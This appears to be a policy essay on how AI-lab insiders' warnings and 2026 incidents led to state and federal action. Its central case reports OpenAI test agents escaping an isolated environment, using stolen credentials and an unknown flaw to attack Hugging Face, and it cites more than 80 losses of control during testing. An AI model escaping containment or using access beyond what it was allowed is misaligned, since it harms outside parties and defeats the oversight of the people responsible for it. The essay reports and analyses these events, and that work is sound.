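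In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to pace the development of AI. thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes a later post by Jasmine Wang, a signatory then at OpenAI, who counted 1,386 names and guessed that they were 8 to 10 per cent of all frontier lab employees. The letter is unusual in addressing the government directly, but no federal agency has the power to set the pace of AI development, so none could have granted the request.

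Members of Congress introduced two relevant bills on 23 July, but neither should be credited to the letter. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had developed the FRONTIER Act from a draft they published in June. The other bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of advanced systems to keep a way to shut them down. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, which is very little time to write a bill.

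### How the Hugging Face attack became public

The attack began on 11 July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped an environment that was supposed to be isolated. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to reach Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to the Illinois Attorney General's Office. OpenAI announced on 21 July that the attackers were its own agents (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of them only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. No employee or journalist had to expose the incident. OpenAI deserves some credit for coming forward, because SB 53 may not have required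 it to report the attack, though staying silent would have been risky while Hugging Face was looking for the attacker.

Two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives months before the attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that quick testing was necessary to keep the releases on schedule. This account comes from *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), which describes a letter from House Democrats that relied on The New York Times, so some context may be missing.

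If the account is accurate, these two employees are the closest known parallel to the engineer, whose managers have also seen the evidence and decided to go ahead. A later experiment supports their concern. OpenAI replayed the records of the attack through its new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead, although it is easier to build a monitor that catches a known attack than one that catches a future attack.

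The employees are not known to have told any official. Under SB 53, in force since January, they might have been able to take the warning to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, if their jobs covered safety incidents and they reasonably believed that the weak monitoring created a catastrophic risk. Bonta's office now alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran these experiments under strict control and constant oversight. If so, an early tip could have given his office reason to check that assurance against the company's records, as in version A, before anyone was hacked.

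### The states' response to the disclosure

Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced a subpoena to OpenAI on 24 August, nearly five weeks after the company's admission (Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026)). Alabama also joined a coalition led by Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, that told OpenAI to preserve its records on pre-release models, safety policies and testing. Forkast describes the demand as preparation for a possible lawsuit, because a company that destroys documents after such a warning can face penalties in court.

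California went further. Bonta announced a formal investigation in September, served a subpoena at the end of the month and sued OpenAI on 16 November, 118 days after the company's admission. He claimed that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about the safety of its testing. He also claimed that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, which in California means a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people.

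The nuisance claim is more relevant to version B, in which the company has published nothing false, because it does not require a false statement. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If a court accepts this, an attorney general might be able to seek an order against a dangerous release without finding a contradiction in the company's safety report. Such a case would still be much harder to win than the present one, because the engineer's model has not harmed anyone. No court has ruled on either claim, and OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

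The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 or so incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be about $400,000, though courts can count violations in ways that make the total far larger. An injunction would matter more to a company of OpenAI's size, since a judge could order it to change how it tests models.

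The Korean news site OhmyNews reported in *AI 인류 장악 확률 33%"... 이조차 낙관적이라는 연구원의 증언* that AI companies had publicly disclosed 13 cases of models escaping their test environments by the end of September, five of them at OpenAI. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The two counts use different definitions and may cover different periods, but the gap suggests that an investigator can learn a good deal that companies don't announce voluntarily.

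It is unclear whether employees helped the investigation. When Bonta's office announced the subpoena, it invited anyone with information about the attack or similar risks to use its online reporting form (California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). An OpenAI employee could have used it without anyone outside the office knowing.

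### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. In a thread on X, he wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that could improve itself, and that people building it believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The thread drew more than 125 million views. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and left before any of his shares vested, which made it hard to claim that he was promoting the company (Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*).

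Coxon's warning gave investigators very little to work with. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He told CNN that current models carried no risk of extinction and that he feared later systems. Anthropic wasn't hiding the danger either. Evan Hubinger, one of its senior safety researchers, replied publicly that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 per cent.

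Politicians responded within days, mostly by rejecting new rules or promising them. Trump dismissed the fear of an AI takeover as a hoax, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation. On 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced a bill on controlling AI agents, but they cited the Hugging Face attack (WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*). The 26 attorneys general sent their letter to Congress about two weeks later, and Bonta's office attributed it to both the incidents and insiders' warnings.

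On 16 September, twenty organisations wrote to the Senate that the summer's incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts" demanded a strong response. At a minimum, they wanted binding government standards, independent audits and a federal floor that left room for state laws. They mentioned whistleblower protection only as one of several other measures that deserved attention (Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026)).

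The attack probably influenced Coxon's warning more than his warning influenced any action over the attack. He pointed to the attack in his posts, and KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that it contributed to his decision to resign. Without OpenAI's disclosure, he might have left more quietly or attracted fewer listeners.

### The New York City Council hearing

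The council's hearing on 5 October, 27 days after Coxon resigned, is the clearest case of officials giving insiders a formal role. Coxon testified with Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind. They said companies were racing to build systems without knowing how to control them, and Kokotajlo asked the industry to be more open and to slow the development of leading models.

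The council also used its subpoena power. Speaker Julie Menin said that Meta agreed to take part, but that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did so only after the council threatened to subpoena them. Their representatives testified under oath. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI did not attend, even after a subpoena to SpaceX (Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own’* (2026)).

The companies' attendance was more useful than their answers. Menin asked them to estimate the probability of catastrophe. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said she did not know, and that neither 1 per cent nor 20 per cent would be acceptable. She also said OpenAI should not train models unless it could make an extremely strong case that people could keep them under control. The council cannot enforce that statement, but an attorney general could quote it if OpenAI later trained a model without making such a case.

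New York City Council members were considering bills to make companies disclose information about AI tools, require outside approval for AI systems in the city, and give whistleblowers a share of the fines from companies that break the law, according to Boston 25 News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*. Another proposal would create a city-run "kill switch". The council does not appear to have passed any of these by early December. Sharing fines could encourage reporting, but a city has limited power over a model trained in California and sold everywhere.

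### The three researchers OpenAI fired

Around 1 October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the company's main technical contact with METR, one of the outside groups OpenAI had allowed to examine its internal records.

OpenAI says it fired the three for breaking clear policies on handling sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. It had reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, the other group examining the attack. The three say they never gave confidential information to outsiders. Korbak says managers told him verbally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was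 my job," he wrote (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

The public evidence isn't enough to settle this. OpenAI hasn't named any document that the researchers shared, so its account is hard to check. But it may have good reasons not to describe sensitive information publicly, and employees who did mishandle it would have an obvious interest in presenting themselves as whistleblowers.

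Their case shows a gap in the law, whoever is right. Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill lists outside evaluators among the people employees can safely report to. Korbak's warnings to managers might be protected if they concerned a catastrophic risk, but his conversations with METR probably would not be. Developers are handing more of the checking to outside evaluators, so employees will often have good reason to talk to them.

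Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, promised to demand answers as soon as the news broke. Four weeks later, on 29 October, he and 19 other House Democrats sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions, due 13 November. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers and to keep its pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. OpenAI does not appear to have answered publicly by early December. House Democrats were in the minority and could not subpoena the company on their own, so it had no legal duty to reply.

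### What set off official action in 2026

The federal government took several actions against or concerning frontier developers in 2026. The table lists those that became public, along with the main state and city actions.

| Official action | Date in 2026 | What came before it | Insiders' known part | Legal power used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's order on early access to frontier models | 2 June | Reports of new hacking abilities and of a model too dangerous to release widely | None | Order to agencies, voluntary for companies |
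| Commerce directive on Claude Fable 5 | 12 June | A way round the model's safeguards, reportedly raised by Amazon's chief executive | None | Export controls |
| FTC inquiry | Summer onwards | Worries about consumers, then the Hugging Face attack | None known | Subpoenas in October |
| Alabama investigation | 24 August | OpenAI's disclosure | None known | Subpoena |
| Senator Hawley's inquiry | September | OpenAI's disclosure | None known | None known |
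| White House Accord | 29 September | Company disclosures, Coxon's resignation, executives' calls to slow down | Indirect | None |
| New York City Council hearing | 5 October | Coxon's resignation and the summer's incidents | Three former employees testified | Subpoena, and threats of others |
| SI Force instructions to Anthropic | October | Anthropic's disclosure of false visa applications | None known | None |
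| House Democrats' letter to OpenAI | 29 October | Press reports of the firings | The researchers' public accounts | None |
| California lawsuit | 16 November | OpenAI's disclosure and its answers to the state | Warnings in the background | Subpoena, then lawsuit |

The order of 2 June illustrates how officials learned about new dangers. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) transcribes a hearing held two days later, at which the subcommittee's chairman, Andy Ogles, praised the order. He described a model that was too dangerous to release publicly but that about 50 large companies had received to find and fix flaws. Officials could have learned all of this from the company and its customers.

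No federal action on the list is known to have started with an insider's report. The Commerce directive, the strongest of them, followed a complaint that reportedly came from the head of another large company. More of the remaining actions followed company disclosures than followed press coverage, though the press mattered in the dispute over the firings.

Timing is weak evidence of cause, and these categories overlap. The Wall Street Journal learned of the firings from people familiar with the matter, some of whom probably worked at OpenAI. A company may also disclose an incident partly because it expects its employees to talk. So insiders could have influenced several of these actions without appearing in the table.

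### Changing the debate and using a power

Coxon changed the debate more than any other AI insider. His posts reached a huge audience, and he helped make the risk of extinction a subject for ordinary politicians. But a city council is the only body known to have used a legal power partly because of his warning, and it did so to get witnesses to appear. No official investigated his former employers because of what he wrote.

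The Hugging Face attack led to subpoenas and a lawsuit, most likely because it had a date, a victim and a company that admitted responsibility. Investigators did not first have to decide whether to believe a warning. Coxon was warning about future systems, and existing law gives an attorney general few ways to act on a prediction.

The engineer's warning would fall between the two. She can point to a specific model, a release date, and test results that others can check, but she can't point to a victim, and her company would probably dispute what the results mean. The 2024 complaint to the SEC is the closest known case of an insider giving a federal agency specific documents about an AI developer, and it has led to no public action.

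Warnings inside a company can also become evidence later. In Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings about ChatGPT (Fischer, in *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*). An employee who writes down her objections may therefore help an official years later, but too late to prevent the release she objected to.

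### The reports nobody can see

This comparison's main weakness is that a successful report may never become public. The SEC keeps its tipsters' identities confidential, False Claims Act suits begin under seal, and SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's public records law. An FTC official said that the agency's chairman had been worried about AI companies before the Hugging Face attack. An insider's tip could have contributed to that worry without the public knowing.

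The known cases are also an unusual sample. People often go public because they have left the company, do not trust the official channels, or want to change policy rather than report one danger. Someone with the engineer's evidence might report privately because she wants quick action and hopes to keep her job. The record is therefore better evidence about public warnings than about private ones, and it does not show that officials ignore insiders.

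California's anonymised summaries, due each year from 2027, could reduce this uncertainty. If the attorney general reviewed employees' reports about OpenAI before July 2026, officials may have had a warning and failed to prevent the attack. If the reports arrived only after the state's public request for information, the disclosure probably encouraged insiders to come forward. If there were no reports, that would suggest that even employees who saw the problem did not use the channel.

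The summaries may not be detailed enough to distinguish these cases. They have to be anonymous, and with so few frontier developers, even a company's name and the month of a report might reveal who sent it. SB 53 also does not require the attorney general's office to publish what it did with each report. The office could add a count of how many reports led to a subpoena, a referral to another agency or no action, without naming anyone, and this would be the best available measure of whether a warning leads to action.

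The summaries will cover only reports that covered employees make to California's attorney general. They will leave out warnings to New York's new office, Congress and federal agencies, as well as reports by contractors and by staff outside SB 53's narrow definition. The SEC publishes the total number of tips it receives each year, but not how many concern AI safety. Unless a federal agency starts counting those separately, the public may learn in 2027 how often insiders warned California's attorney general, but it will not know how many warned federal officials.
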